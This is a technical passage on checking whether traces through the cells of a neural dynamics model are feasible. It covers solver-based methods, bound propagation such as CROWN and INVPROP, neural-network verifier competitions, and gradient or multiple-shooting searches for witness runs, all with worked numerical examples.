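For the feasible trace P0→P1→P1→P3, simplex might first return x₀ = 0.125, x₁ = 0.25, x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = 0.9, with the subtracted ReLU in the last copy at 0.1. Its input is 4 × 0.5 − 2 = 0, so its output should be 0. Correcting the output raises x₃ to 1, which is still in P3, and the result is a witness run that took no splits. (MILP solvers also have heuristics that can turn a fractional solution into a true one.)

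Marabou (2019), the successor to Reluplex, keeps this approach and adds stronger methods for tightening bounds. Tighter bounds fix more ReLUs as either active or inactive, so Marabou no longer has to repair or split them.

Some newer tools combine clause learning with reasoning designed for neural networks. NeuralSAT, for example, follows the same general scheme as Z3 but checks for conflicts using an abstraction of the network, according to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

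Clause learning could be particularly useful for traces because the copies of the network are identical. In the four-step example, a₂ and a₃ can't both be 0, since x₃ would then be 4x₁, which is at least 0.8. This conflict depends only on x₁ being at least 0.2 and x₃ being at most 0.6, so the same clause holds wherever a trace visits P1 three times in a row. A tool could reuse it at other steps or in later traces.

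### Smooth activations and δ-satisfiability

Functions such as tanh and the sigmoid cannot be split into a finite set of linear cases. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Verisig* that if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true, then reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always answer the query. They proved decidability without the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, given bounded inputs and some conditions on the parameters.

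The solver dReal handles such functions by answering a slightly weaker question. Its user chooses a small number δ, and dReal gives one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original constraints have no solution, so the trace is spurious.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that the constraints have a solution once each of them is loosened by δ. The original constraints may or may not have one.

Suppose x₁ = tanh(x₀), with x₀ in [0, 1], and states with x₁ ≥ 0.762 are unsafe. x₁ is at most tanh(1), about 0.7616, so the network is safe. With δ = 0.001, the loosened threshold is 0.761 and dReal may answer "δ-satisfiable". With δ = 0.0001, even the loosened constraints have no solution, so dReal must answer "unsatisfiable".

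Small errors in the links between steps can add up over a long trace. If each step can double the difference between two states, as f does in the running example, an error of δ per step can grow to (2ᵏ − 1)δ after k steps. With δ = 0.001 and ten steps, the error can reach 1.023, which is more than the range of states in the example. A "δ-satisfiable" answer is therefore only a provisional "yes", and a tool has to test it by running the network from the solver's x₀.

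Ivanov and colleagues compared a MILP solver, which used piecewise-linear bounds on each sigmoid, with Verisig, which rewrites the network as a hybrid system and computes its reachable states with the tool Flow*. They trained networks of increasing size to control an underpowered car on a hill. At similar levels of approximation, the MILP method was faster on small networks and those with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly. The comparison used single networks, but unrolling a trace also adds depth. For example, ten copies of a model with two hidden layers have twenty hidden layers in total.

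### NP-completeness

Deciding whether a ReLU network maps some point of one set into another is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is hard by building networks that encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas. Akintunde and colleagues used the same construction for a neural agent in an environment that copies the agent's action into its state. They concluded that deciding whether the agent can reach a target set is NP-complete, both for one step and for any given number of steps.

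Unless P = NP, no solver can decide every such query in polynomial time. A witness run showing that a trace is feasible is quick to check, but there may be no short proof that a trace is infeasible.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it doesn't determine how long a particular trace will take to check. A trace from a trained model may be easier because its cells fix most of the ReLUs as active or inactive, or because the first relaxation is already infeasible. Checking a longer trace remains NP-complete, since one step is already NP-complete and the query grows linearly with the number of steps k. The running time can still increase steeply with k, because each added copy of the network gives the solver more cases to search.

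Experiments by Hosseini and colleagues show that networks of similar size can differ greatly in how hard they are to check. They used one algorithm to check whether recurrent policies always keep a pole balanced on a cart, with four different limits on the pole's angle. A policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons took between 5 and 12 seconds for each limit. For a policy with one layer of 32 neurons, one check took 41 seconds, another took more than two hours, and two reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds. Part of the difference is due to search depth, since the algorithm searched eight or nine steps deep in the slow cases.

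Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that, with no limit on the number of steps, reachability is undecidable for neural agents in environments that can respond in several ways. A query about one trace of a ReLU network avoids this problem because the trace has a fixed, finite number of steps, and so there are finitely many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to check.

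### What a "no" gives back

A solver that finds a trace spurious can often return more than the verdict. The most detailed evidence is a set of multipliers. Whenever a linear program has no solution, some weighted sum of its constraints reduces to an obvious contradiction, a fact known as Farkas' lemma. For P0→P1→P3, the weights are:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x₂ = 2x₁ − y₂ | 1 |
| x₁ = 2x₀ − y₁ | 2 |
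| y₁ ≥ 0 | 2 |
| y₂ ≥ 0 | 1 |
| x₀ ≤ 0.2 | 4 |
| x₂ ≥ 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.6 | 0 |

The two equations combine to give x₂ = 4x₀ − 2y₁ − y₂. The bounds then require x₂ to be at most 0.8 and at least 0.9, which is impossible. If the solver branches, the proof needs one set of multipliers for each discarded subproblem at the end of a branch. The four-step trace needs three sets with the loose bounds but only one with the tighter bounds.

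The multipliers also indicate how close the trace is to being feasible. The weight of 4 on x₀ ≤ 0.2 means that raising this limit by 0.01 raises the bound on x₂ by 0.04. The same proof therefore works for any initial cell whose upper limit is below 0.225. At 0.225 the proof fails, because the run 0.225→0.45→0.9 reaches the unsafe cell.

A less detailed answer is an irreducible infeasible subset, which is a set of constraints that has no solution but would have one if any single constraint were removed. A tool can find such a subset by removing one constraint at a time, solving the query again, and restoring the constraint only if the query now has a solution. This takes about one solver call per constraint tested, though treating a whole copy of the network as one constraint can save time.

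For P0→P1→P1→P1→P3, one irreducible subset contains only x₁ ∈ P1, x₂ ≤ 0.6, x₃ ≤ 0.6 and the two copies of f that link these states. Because this subset includes neither the initial set nor the unsafe cell, it proves that no run can visit P1 three times in a row, and the CEGAR loop can exclude every trace that does so.

The same query has another irreducible subset, which replaces x₁ ≤ 0.6 with x₀ ≤ 0.2 and the first copy of f, but the proof from this subset applies only to runs that start at or below 0.2. The subset a tool finds depends on the order in which it tries to remove constraints. To get the more general result here, it should try the constraints on the initial state first.

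A third option is to find the shortest infeasible prefix of the trace. In the same example, P0→P1→P1 has a witness run but P0→P1→P1→P1 does not, so every trace that begins with those four cells is spurious. The prefix also locates the dead-end states for refinement, which here are the values that x₂ can take in P1.

A tool can search for this prefix by adding one step at a time or by binary search, which works because every extension of an infeasible prefix is also infeasible. Binary search needs fewer queries, but some may be long and slow. Adding one step at a time may refute a trace early, even when the complete query would exceed the time limit.

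### Experiments with neural agents

Most published multi-step experiments concern a neural network that controls a system, not a trace through cells of a learned model, but the queries have a similar form. The 2018 work by Akintunde and colleagues is especially close because it includes learned parts of the dynamics. They implemented their encoding in a tool called NSVerify and tested it on a simulated pendulum controlled by a ReLU network. The equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, so they trained more ReLU networks to approximate those functions and included these networks in each step.

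One step of this system gave a MILP with 246 binary variables, 729 continuous variables and 1,214 constraints, which the commercial solver Gurobi solved in about 50 milliseconds. The multi-step queries tested whether the pendulum's angle could still be above a given threshold after n steps. They constrained the first and last states but no cells in between. Across four thresholds on a desktop computer, Gurobi took 0.06 seconds for one step, 3 to 8 seconds for five and 77 to 150 seconds for eight. The eight-step program had nearly 2,000 binary variables.

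Akintunde and colleagues also compared NSVerify with four other tools on 81 properties of single networks. Every query was infeasible by design, so each tool had to prove a "no". Within two hours per query, the tools solved the following shares:

| Tool | Method | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| MIP | MILP | 69% |
| Planet | SMT and MILP techniques | 64% |
| NSVerify | MILP | 63% |
| Reluplex | SMT with an extended simplex algorithm | 53% |
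| BaB | Branch and bound | 30% |

These results show no clear advantage for MILP or SMT, and they come from early versions of tools from 2017 and 2018. In 2021, Amir, Schapira and Katz used Marabou, an SMT-based solver, to answer multi-step queries in bounded checks of policies trained by reinforcement learning.

In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues measured how much propagated bounds help when the controller has memory. Before calling the MILP solver, their method computes an interval for each neuron at each time step and removes the binary variable for every ReLU whose input can't change sign.

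They illustrate this with a small recurrent network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1]. Its output at each step is z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z′), where z′ is the previous output, y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Interval bounds alone let z grow by 1 per step, which is too loose to prove that z is at most 2 after three steps. But the bounds also imply that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ = x₁ + x₂. The remaining exact constraints then imply that y₁ never exceeds y₂, so z stays at 0.

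For a larger test, Hosseini and colleagues trained a controller with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons to land a simulated spacecraft. They checked whether the spacecraft's angle would be within a limit after a given number of steps. The table gives the range of running times across three limits for their method and two earlier ones. The 2019 method unrolls the recurrent network into an ordinary one, and the 2023 method encodes the recurrent network directly.

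| Steps | Unrolled network (2019) | Direct MILP (2023) | MILP with propagated bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | 0.1 s or less |
| 3 | 414–440 s | 26–29 s | 0.2–15 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 8 | over 10,000 s | 336–394 s | 193–287 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

Hosseini and colleagues report an improvement over the 2023 method of about an order of magnitude for larger numbers of steps, but their figures at ten steps show a speed-up of 3.5 to 4 times. The much larger gains come at one and two steps, and for one of the three limits at three steps, where the bounds decide the query without a MILP solver. The direct encoding had already made a bigger difference, running about 100 times faster than unrolling at five steps.

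None of these queries contained the intermediate cells of a trace, so the times don't carry over directly to full-trace queries.

### Current solvers

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives a more recent comparison of solvers. It ran for the seventh time in 2026, in Lisbon (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2025 competition ranked seven tools, which did not include Marabou. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

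The 2025 scoring strongly favoured caution, with 10 points for a correct answer, a 150-point penalty for an incorrect one, and zero for a timeout or "unknown". If tools disagreed, a tool that reported a violation had to provide an input that the organizers could run through the network, just as a feasible trace needs a witness run.

These tools now combine the methods, according to the developers' descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. α,β-CROWN computes bounds on a graphics processor and uses branch and bound, using each split to tighten the bounds. For smaller networks, it can also build a MILP from those bounds. NeuralSAT uses Gurobi to solve linear programs within its SMT-style search.

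The ranking is only a rough guide for trace checking. The 2025 competition covered image classifiers and many other networks, and its scores don't measure how well a tool exploits repeated copies of one network or constraints on the states between them.

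## When is bound propagation enough to rule a trace out?

Bound propagation avoids the search over combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, which can take up much of a solver's time. For each step of the trace, it computes a range that contains every state the network can reach, then checks whether that range overlaps the cell for that step. If there is no overlap at some step, the trace is spurious. The ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the method can rarely prove that a trace is feasible. It works best when the cells are small enough that most ReLUs stay active or stay inactive across each cell, and when runs miss one of the cells by a clear margin.

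### Intervals

The simplest version, interval propagation, gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound and computes these layer by layer. Take the interval [0.4, 0.6], which holds the states that a run can be in after following P0→P1→P1. For f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2), the calculation is:

- ReLU(2x) lies in [0.8, 1.2].
- 4x − 2 lies in [−0.4, 0.4], so ReLU(4x − 2) lies in [0, 0.4].
- The difference lies in [0.8 − 0.4, 1.2 − 0] = [0.4, 1.2].

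The true range is [0.8, 1]. To reach the computed lower bound of 0.4, x would have to be 0.4 in the first ReLU and 0.6 in the second. Interval propagation allows this because it doesn't record that both ReLUs receive the same x. The error grows quickly. A second step, starting from [0.4, 1.2], gives [0.8, 2.4] − [0, 2.8] = [−2, 2.4], while the true range after two steps is [0, 0.4].

Even bounds this wide contain every true run, so the trace is spurious if the bounds on xᵢ do not overlap the cell Cᵢ at some step i. If they overlap every cell, the test is inconclusive. In the running example, interval bounds overlap every cell of both P0→P1→P1→P3, which is feasible, and P0→P1→P1→P1→P3, which is spurious.

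(There is one exception. If the bounds lie entirely inside the trace's cell at every step, and the last cell is entirely unsafe, every starting state gives a witness run. This is rare, because runs from one cell usually spread over several others.)

*Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models* (2018) describes an early step-by-step method for neural dynamics models and demonstrates it on a magnetic levitation system. The method computes a reachable set after each step and checks whether the set overlaps the unsafe region. The error accumulates at each layer, so deep networks need a much finer division of the input space.

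### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. They use the triangle from the previous section, which confines the output y of an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] by

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For x in [0.4, 0.6], the second ReLU has z = 4x − 2, l = −0.4 and u = 0.4. The last inequality becomes y ≤ 2x − 0.8. Since f(x) = 2x − y, the triangle gives:

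- f(x) ≥ 2x − (2x − 0.8) = 0.8
- f(x) ≤ 2x and f(x) ≤ 2x − (4x − 2) = 2 − 2x, which together allow at most 1, at x = 0.5.

The result is [0.8, 1], the true range. This is enough to refute P0→P1→P1→P1→P3, which the interval bounds left undecided.

Applying the full triangle to a large network means solving many linear programs. CROWN, a method published in 2018, needs no such solver because it keeps only one line below each ReLU and one above. The upper line is the one in the triangle. The lower line is y ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. To find a lower bound on an output, the method works backwards:

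1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive, or with its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Repeat for the layer before, until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the input box, by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the smaller value.

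Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare the running time of one bound propagation pass to that of computing a gradient. The same procedure works for tanh, sine and products, as long as the tool has valid linear bounds for each.

The choice of α can determine whether the bound is useful. In the example, the upper bound on f is 2x − α(4x − 2). If α is 0 or 1, its maximum on [0.4, 0.6] is 1.2, no better than interval propagation. If α is 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is exactly 1. A refinement called α-CROWN finds good values of α by gradient ascent.

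A cell in the trace can remove the need for a relaxation. Suppose a finer grid contains the cell [0.75, 1] and a trace starting in [0.4, 0.6] requires x₁ to be in it. Then 4x₁ − 2 is at least 1, so the second ReLU is always active and f(x₁) = 2 − 2x₁. Linear bounds put x₂ in [0, 0.5], compared with the [−2, 2.4] that intervals gave without the cell. If the tool also uses the first step's bound of [0.8, 1], it gets the true range, [0, 0.4]. Interval propagation from [0.75, 1] still gives [−0.5, 1], even though no ReLU is unstable, because it bounds 2x₁ and 4x₁ − 2 separately.

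### Tightening from both ends

A cell also restricts the states before it. If x₃ has to lie in P1, any value of x₂ that f maps outside P1 can't belong to a witness run. A tool can use this in a loop:

1. Start with the cells as bounds, so that Bᵢ = Cᵢ for every step, and restrict B₀ to initial states and Bₖ to unsafe ones.
2. Go forward. Bound f on Bᵢ₋₁ and intersect the result with Bᵢ.
3. Go backward. Bound the states of Bᵢ that f can map into Bᵢ₊₁, and discard the rest of Bᵢ.
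4. Recompute which ReLUs are unstable, and repeat steps 2 and 3 while the bounds keep shrinking.

If any Bᵢ becomes empty, the trace is spurious. The loop never discards a state that lies on a witness run, so it can stop after any pass and hand its bounds to a solver.

With this loop, even interval propagation can refute P0→P1→P1→P1→P3. The first forward pass puts x₁ in [0.2, 0.4], x₂ in [0.4, 0.6], x₃ in [0.4, 0.6] and x₄ in [0.9, 1], so no set is empty. The backward pass uses x₃ = 2x₂ − y, where y is the second ReLU's term. Since x₃ is at most 0.6 and y is at most 0.4, 2x₂ is at most 1 and x₂ is at most 0.5. The second ReLU is therefore inactive for every remaining x₂, so the next forward pass computes x₃ = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8 and lies outside P1.

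On a feasible trace, the loop narrows down where a witness run can start. For P0→P1→P1→P3, x₃ must be at least 0.9. The triangle gives x₃ ≤ 2x₂ and x₃ ≤ 2 − 2x₂, so x₂ lies in [0.45, 0.55]. Propagating back two more steps puts x₀ in [0.1125, 0.1375], which is the exact set of starting states found earlier. Interval propagation instead lowers the upper bound on x₂ over repeated passes, from 0.6 to 0.575, 0.5625 and 0.55625, approaching 0.55 without reaching it. A tool therefore needs a rule for stopping when the gains become small.

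### How to compute the backward step

Ordinary bound propagation uses constraints on the input only, so it can't carry out step 3 directly. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, add the output constraint to the quantity they minimise, with a multiplier γ ≥ 0. Take the step from P0 to P1, where x₁ = 2x₀ and x₁ must be at least 0.2. Whenever that constraint holds, γ(0.2 − x₁) is zero or negative, so

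x₀ ≥ x₀ + γ(0.2 − x₁) = (1 − 2γ)x₀ + 0.2γ.

The minimum of the right-hand side over P0 is therefore a valid lower bound on x₀. With γ = 0 the bound is 0, which P0 already gives. With γ = 0.5 it is 0.1, which is exact, and with γ = 1 it is 0 again. The method, called INVPROP, adjusts γ and the slopes α together by gradient ascent, and applies the same idea to neurons inside the network. A later constraint can affect every layer before it, so INVPROP has to go over the layers repeatedly.

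Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a double integrator, a simple model of a body's position and speed, under a neural controller. They bounded the set of states from which the body would be inside an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP took about 18 seconds and returned a bound with 1.46 times the volume of the true set, as estimated from a million samples. ReBReach-LP, an earlier method based on linear programming, took 43 seconds and returned a bound with about 4,000 times the true volume. Much of the gain came from tightening INVPROP's bound repeatedly, which shrank its volume by four orders of magnitude.

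Output constraints help more on that problem because the input constraints carry little information. The gain was smaller on an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, where the input constraints were already strong. Of 116 difficult queries, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 48 on its own and six more with INVPROP. A trace constrains its states at both ends and in between, so the benefit may depend on how narrow the cells are. The computation needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth. Kotha and colleagues suggest applying output constraints only to the layers near the output. For a trace, this could mean using each cell to tighten only the copy of the network just before it.

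Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, work backwards from the unsafe set in systems with known dynamics and a neural controller. They first ignore the controller and find a box that contains every state from which some allowed action leads to the unsafe set. They then compute linear bounds on the controller over that box and use linear programs to shrink the box. In a neural dynamics model, the transition itself is the unknown part, so the first step isn't available in this form. But the trace's cell can replace the box, since it already limits the region over which the tool has to relax the network.

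Their paper also shows why the direction of the analysis can matter. A robot passes either above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. A single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle, so the forward analysis can't prove safety. The sets computed backwards from the obstacle never meet the robot's starting region, which proves that the robot is safe. A trace avoids part of this problem if its cells separate the two routes, because the tool then checks each route on its own.

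*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2025) computes exact backward sets for systems with ReLU controllers when the rest of the system is linear and known. The network adds no error, but the description of the sets has to represent all of the network's nonlinear behaviour.

### One step at a time or all at once

The loop above uses step-by-step propagation, storing a box after each step and computing the next bounds from that box alone. This loses little precision with one state variable, because a continuous function maps an interval to an interval, but with two variables a box can contain combinations of values that no run reaches.

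Bound propagation can give loose bounds even for a model with no ReLUs. Suppose the model maps (p, q) to (p + q, p − q), and both variables start in [0, 1]. After one step, the first variable lies in [0, 2] and the second in [−1, 1]. Bounding the next step from that box puts both variables in [−1, 3]. But two steps of this model double p and q, so the true range is [0, 2] for each. The bounds are loose because the box after the first step includes pairs the model can't reach, such as (2, 1). The first variable can be 2 only if p and q are both 1, and the second is then 0.

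A joint encoding keeps both steps in one calculation, so the terms can cancel. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, prove that this never gives wider bounds than the step-by-step calculation if the verifier relaxes each layer independently. Any solution of the joint problem also solves the step-by-step problem, because the same values satisfy each stage. The step-by-step problem may have extra solutions, which can only widen the bounds. The argument still holds if both problems include the cells of a trace.

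The theorem covers the triangle relaxation, CROWN-style backward linear bounds and complete verifiers for ReLU networks. It doesn't cover methods that carry linear bounds forward from the input. Chen and colleagues found that forward linear bounds on a network that imitates an oscillator were wider over two joint steps than over two separate ones, so unrolling may not help a tool that uses this kind of propagation.

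They measured the difference using the triangle relaxation on a neural model of a pole balanced on a cart, which had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The step-by-step bounds became too wide to be useful within eight steps, while the joint bounds were still useful after 30. But the joint calculation took 161.3 seconds of solver time over the first eight steps, compared with 3.1 seconds for the step-by-step one. With CROWN-style bounds on a more complex model of the same system, both methods became too loose after three steps, so unrolling can't make up for a weak relaxation.

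A tool can get part of the benefit with less computation by joining a few steps at a time and storing a box only after each group. It can also store a shape with more sides than a box. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the two approaches narrowed when they used eight sides instead of four. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) describes a method that chooses the directions of the sides to suit each system. Narrow cells in a trace help in a similar way by cutting off some of the false combinations at every step.

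### Splitting until the bounds decide

Sometimes no single cell rules out all the starting states. Suppose that a verifier bounds every state of P0→P1→P1→P1→P3 from P0 alone, without intersecting with the cells on the way. The true ranges of x₁ to x₄ are [0, 0.4], [0, 0.8], [0, 1] and [0, 1]. Each overlaps its cell, so even perfect bounds decide nothing. But if the verifier divides P0 into three pieces, each piece misses a cell:

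| Starting states | Bound | Cell missed |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.09] | x₁ ≤ 0.18 | P1 at step 1 |
| [0.09, 0.16] | x₃ ≥ 0.72 | P1 at step 3 |
| [0.16, 0.2] | x₂ ≥ 0.64 | P1 at step 2 |

This is branch and bound, as in a MILP solver, but with propagated bounds instead of a linear program for each piece. The verifier discards a piece once its bounds miss some cell and splits the pieces that remain. It has to prove that every starting state violates the first cell constraint, or the second, and so on. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN can check such alternatives in parallel. The tool accepts only boxes as input domains, so for a polyhedral initial cell, the query can use a surrounding box and add "x₀ lies outside the cell" as another alternative.

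A verifier can split either the input box or the individual ReLUs. Splitting the input works well when there are few input variables, and shrinking the box tightens every bound in the network. One common rule halves the longest side. Another halves the side with the largest product of its length and the size of its coefficient in the linear bound. But if a trace has free actions, every step adds inputs to split.

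Splitting a ReLU into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 removes its relaxation error from both. β-CROWN includes each case's constraint in the bound through a multiplier, much as INVPROP does for an output constraint. Once the verifier has split all the unstable ReLUs, no relaxation error remains, so bound propagation with ReLU splits can be complete.

The order of the splits affects how many pieces the verifier needs. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, treat each failed bound as a spurious counterexample, which makes the search a CEGAR loop of its own. They use the signs of the linear bound's coefficients to find the corner of the input box that minimises the bound. If the real network also violates the property there, the search ends. Otherwise, they split a neuron whose relaxation error contributed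 to the false violation at that point.

They illustrate this with two neurons of equal weight. One has inputs in [−2, 18] and the other in [−4, 4], so a rule based on width would split the first. But at the false counterexample, their inputs are 8 and 0, and the upper lines of their relaxations are too high by 1 and 2 respectively. Splitting the narrower neuron therefore removes the larger error. In a trace check, the false counterexample would also be a candidate starting point for a witness run, and one that takes little compute to find.

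α,β-CROWN combines these methods. For control problems, Li and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with a gradient search for a counterexample, then tries one pass of bound propagation without splitting, and begins branch and bound, usually under a time limit, only if both fail. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at the same time.

Ladner and colleagues report that the version of α,β-CROWN entered in VNN-COMP 2026 took first place among thirteen tools, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Besides α and β, it uses cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove false solutions from the relaxation. Its GenBaB component extends branch and bound to nonlinearities other than ReLU, which matters for models with tanh or trigonometric terms. Ladner and colleagues write that most tools handled most of the benchmarks in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format, but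 they don't say how well any tool uses linked copies of one network.

### Shrinking the network

Another approach makes the network smaller by merging neurons. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge them so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. A proof that the smaller network's output stays under a threshold therefore also holds for the original. If the smaller network produces a spurious counterexample, they split some merged neurons again. In most of their tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the solver Marabou performed significantly better with this method than without it. However, the method can merge only neurons that affect the output in the same way, and separating neurons by their effect can first make the network up to four times larger. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022),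 in *Abstraction and Refinement*, reduce this growth to a factor of two, but merging can still be very inaccurate. In one of their small examples, it raises an output from 5 to 15. Such errors cause spurious counterexamples, and each refinement makes the network larger again. Their tool also replaces some neurons with constants, and cut the running time of the solvers Marabou and Planet by up to 86.3% and 78.0%. However, both solvers predate the current leaders, and Li, Song and Li note that state-of-the-art complete verifiers relax neurons instead of merging them. Traces are probably a hard case for merging, because they limit many state variables from above and below, so the same neuron can help to satisfy one constraint and violate another.

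## How can gradient search find a run that follows the trace?

Bound propagation can prove that a trace is spurious but rarely that it is feasible. Gradient search can prove only that a trace is feasible. It takes a guessed run of the network, measures how far the run is from following the trace, and adjusts the starting state to reduce that distance. If the distance reaches zero, the run is a witness that the trace is feasible.

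### A loss that is zero on witness runs

For a trace C₀→C₁→…→Cₖ, the loss of a starting state x₀ is

L(x₀) = dist(x₀, C₀)² + dist(x₁, C₁)² + … + dist(xₖ, Cₖ)²,

where x₁, …, xₖ are the later states of the run from x₀, and dist(xᵢ, Cᵢ) is the distance from xᵢ to the nearest point of Cᵢ. Here C₀ contains only initial states and Cₖ only unsafe ones. A term is zero when its state lies in the right cell, so the whole loss is zero exactly when the run is a witness. If the model has inputs, the loss also depends on u₀, …, uₖ₋₁, and the search adjusts them too. State variables with very different ranges need rescaling first, or the largest one will dominate the sum.

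Take P0→P1→P1→P3 and the guess x₀ = 0.05. The run is 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4. Its second state is 0.1 short of P1 and its last is 0.5 short of P3, so the loss is 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26. The network doubles each state on this run, which means that x₁ = 2x₀ and x₃ = 8x₀. The gradient is therefore

−2(0.1)(2) − 2(0.5)(8) = −0.4 − 8 = −8.4.

The gradient is negative, so increasing x₀ reduces the loss. A step of size 0.01 moves x₀ by 0.084, to 0.134. The new run is 0.134→0.268→0.536→0.928, which follows the trace. The search needs two steps of the same size if it starts from the other end of P0, at x₀ = 0.2.

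On a larger network, backpropagation computes the gradient, as it does in training. One gradient takes about as much computation as a few evaluations of the unrolled network, so a tool can try many starting states in the time a solver takes on one hard query.

### Why longer traces are harder

The effect of x₀ on xₖ is the product of the network's slopes at each step. In the running example, every slope is 2 or −2, so the product has size 2ᵏ. Suppose a trace stays in P0 for seven more steps before continuing to P1, P1 and P3, which makes its horizon 10. The trace is feasible, but its witness runs start between about 0.00088 and 0.00107, an interval 1/1,024 as wide as P0. At x₀ = 0.0005, the gradient is about −830. With a step size of 0.01, one update would move x₀ to about 8.3, far outside P0. The search would need a step size of about 0.0000006 to land in the interval.

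Slopes below 1 cause the opposite problem. With a slope of 0.5 at each step, the product after ten steps is less than 0.001, so the last cell has almost no influence on x₀. ReLUs can make the gradient zero. A model that consisted only of ReLU(4x − 2) would map every state below 0.5 to 0, so small changes to x₀ would not affect the rest of the run. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines gradient search with particle swarm optimisation partly to avoid vanishing and exploding gradients, since particle swarm optimisation needs only values of the loss.

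The search can also stop at a local minimum. The trace P0→P1→P2→P1→P3 has witness runs that start between 0.18125 and 0.19375. But with small steps, every search that starts below 0.125 ends near x₀ = 0.074, where the run is

0.074 → 0.148 → 0.296 → 0.591 → 0.817.

This run misses three cells and has a loss of about 0.10. To reach the witnesses, x₀ would have to pass through 0.125, where the loss rises to 0.98. Restarting from random points helps because three-eighths of P0 lies on the same side of that barrier as the witnesses. With five random starts, there is about a 90% chance that at least one succeeds.

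### Optimising every state separately

The method so far is called single shooting, because it optimises x₀ and the inputs and lets the network determine the rest of the run. Multiple shooting makes every state a free variable. It keeps each xᵢ in its cell and minimises the gaps between the network's predictions and the states that are supposed to follow:

G = ‖x₁ − f(x₀)‖² + ‖x₂ − f(x₁)‖² + … + ‖xₖ − f(xₖ₋₁)‖².

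Each term contains only one copy of the network, so no gradient has to pass through k steps, and a tool can evaluate the copies in parallel. The trace can also provide starting guesses, because its cells give a rough position for every state.

On the trace with the local minimum, the midpoints of the cells are 0.1, 0.4, 0.75, 0.4 and 0.95. Single shooting from x₀ = 0.1 would get stuck. Multiple shooting from these five values, with gradient steps of size 0.1, changes x₀ to 0.18, then 0.172, then 0.1912. After the third step the states still don't quite join up, but the real run from 0.1912 goes through 0.382, 0.765, 0.470 and 0.941, which follows the trace. It therefore helps to run the network from the current x₀ every few steps instead of waiting for the gaps to close.

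### Why a small gap is not a witness

If all the gaps are zero, the states form a run. If they are small but nonzero, there may be no witness run nearby, or none at all. For the spurious trace P0→P1→P3, multiple shooting can reach the states 0.2, 0.44 and 0.9. The network maps 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.44 to 0.88, so the gaps are only 0.04 and 0.02. But the real run from 0.2 ends at 0.8, which misses the unsafe cell by 0.1. If that cell began at 0.801, the trace would still be spurious, and the gaps could be as small as 0.0004 and 0.0002.

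Gaps grow when a tool replays the run, just as the errors that dReal allows can grow from step to step. In large learned models, this growth can be extreme. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, studied planning with networks that predict the next state from images. When they changed states far from a goal slightly along the gradient, the model predicted the goal as the next state. An optimiser that is free to adjust states can use such changes to close the gaps without finding a sensible route.

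Their planner, GRASP, blocks gradients through the network's state inputs. It adds noise to the states so that they can leave local minima, and it periodically runs the whole model from the true starting state and improves the actions on that run. Psenka and colleagues report success rates up to 10% higher than those of existing planners, in less than half the computing time. They also prove that without these gradients, a loss ignores how the network responds to changes in state and cannot have only true runs as its minima. The method therefore needs the periodic full run, and so does a feasibility check.

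### Splicing segments of hybrid systems

*A Trajectory Splicing Approach to Concretizing Counterexamples for Hybrid Systems* (Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2013) used multiple shooting, a method from optimal control, to look for real runs behind abstract counterexamples. Its abstract counterexamples are sequences of modes rather than cells. The method places one segment of a run in each mode, then minimises the sum of the gaps between the end of each segment and the start of the next. It varies the starting state of each segment and the time spent in its mode. A neural dynamics model would need only the states, because every segment lasts one step.

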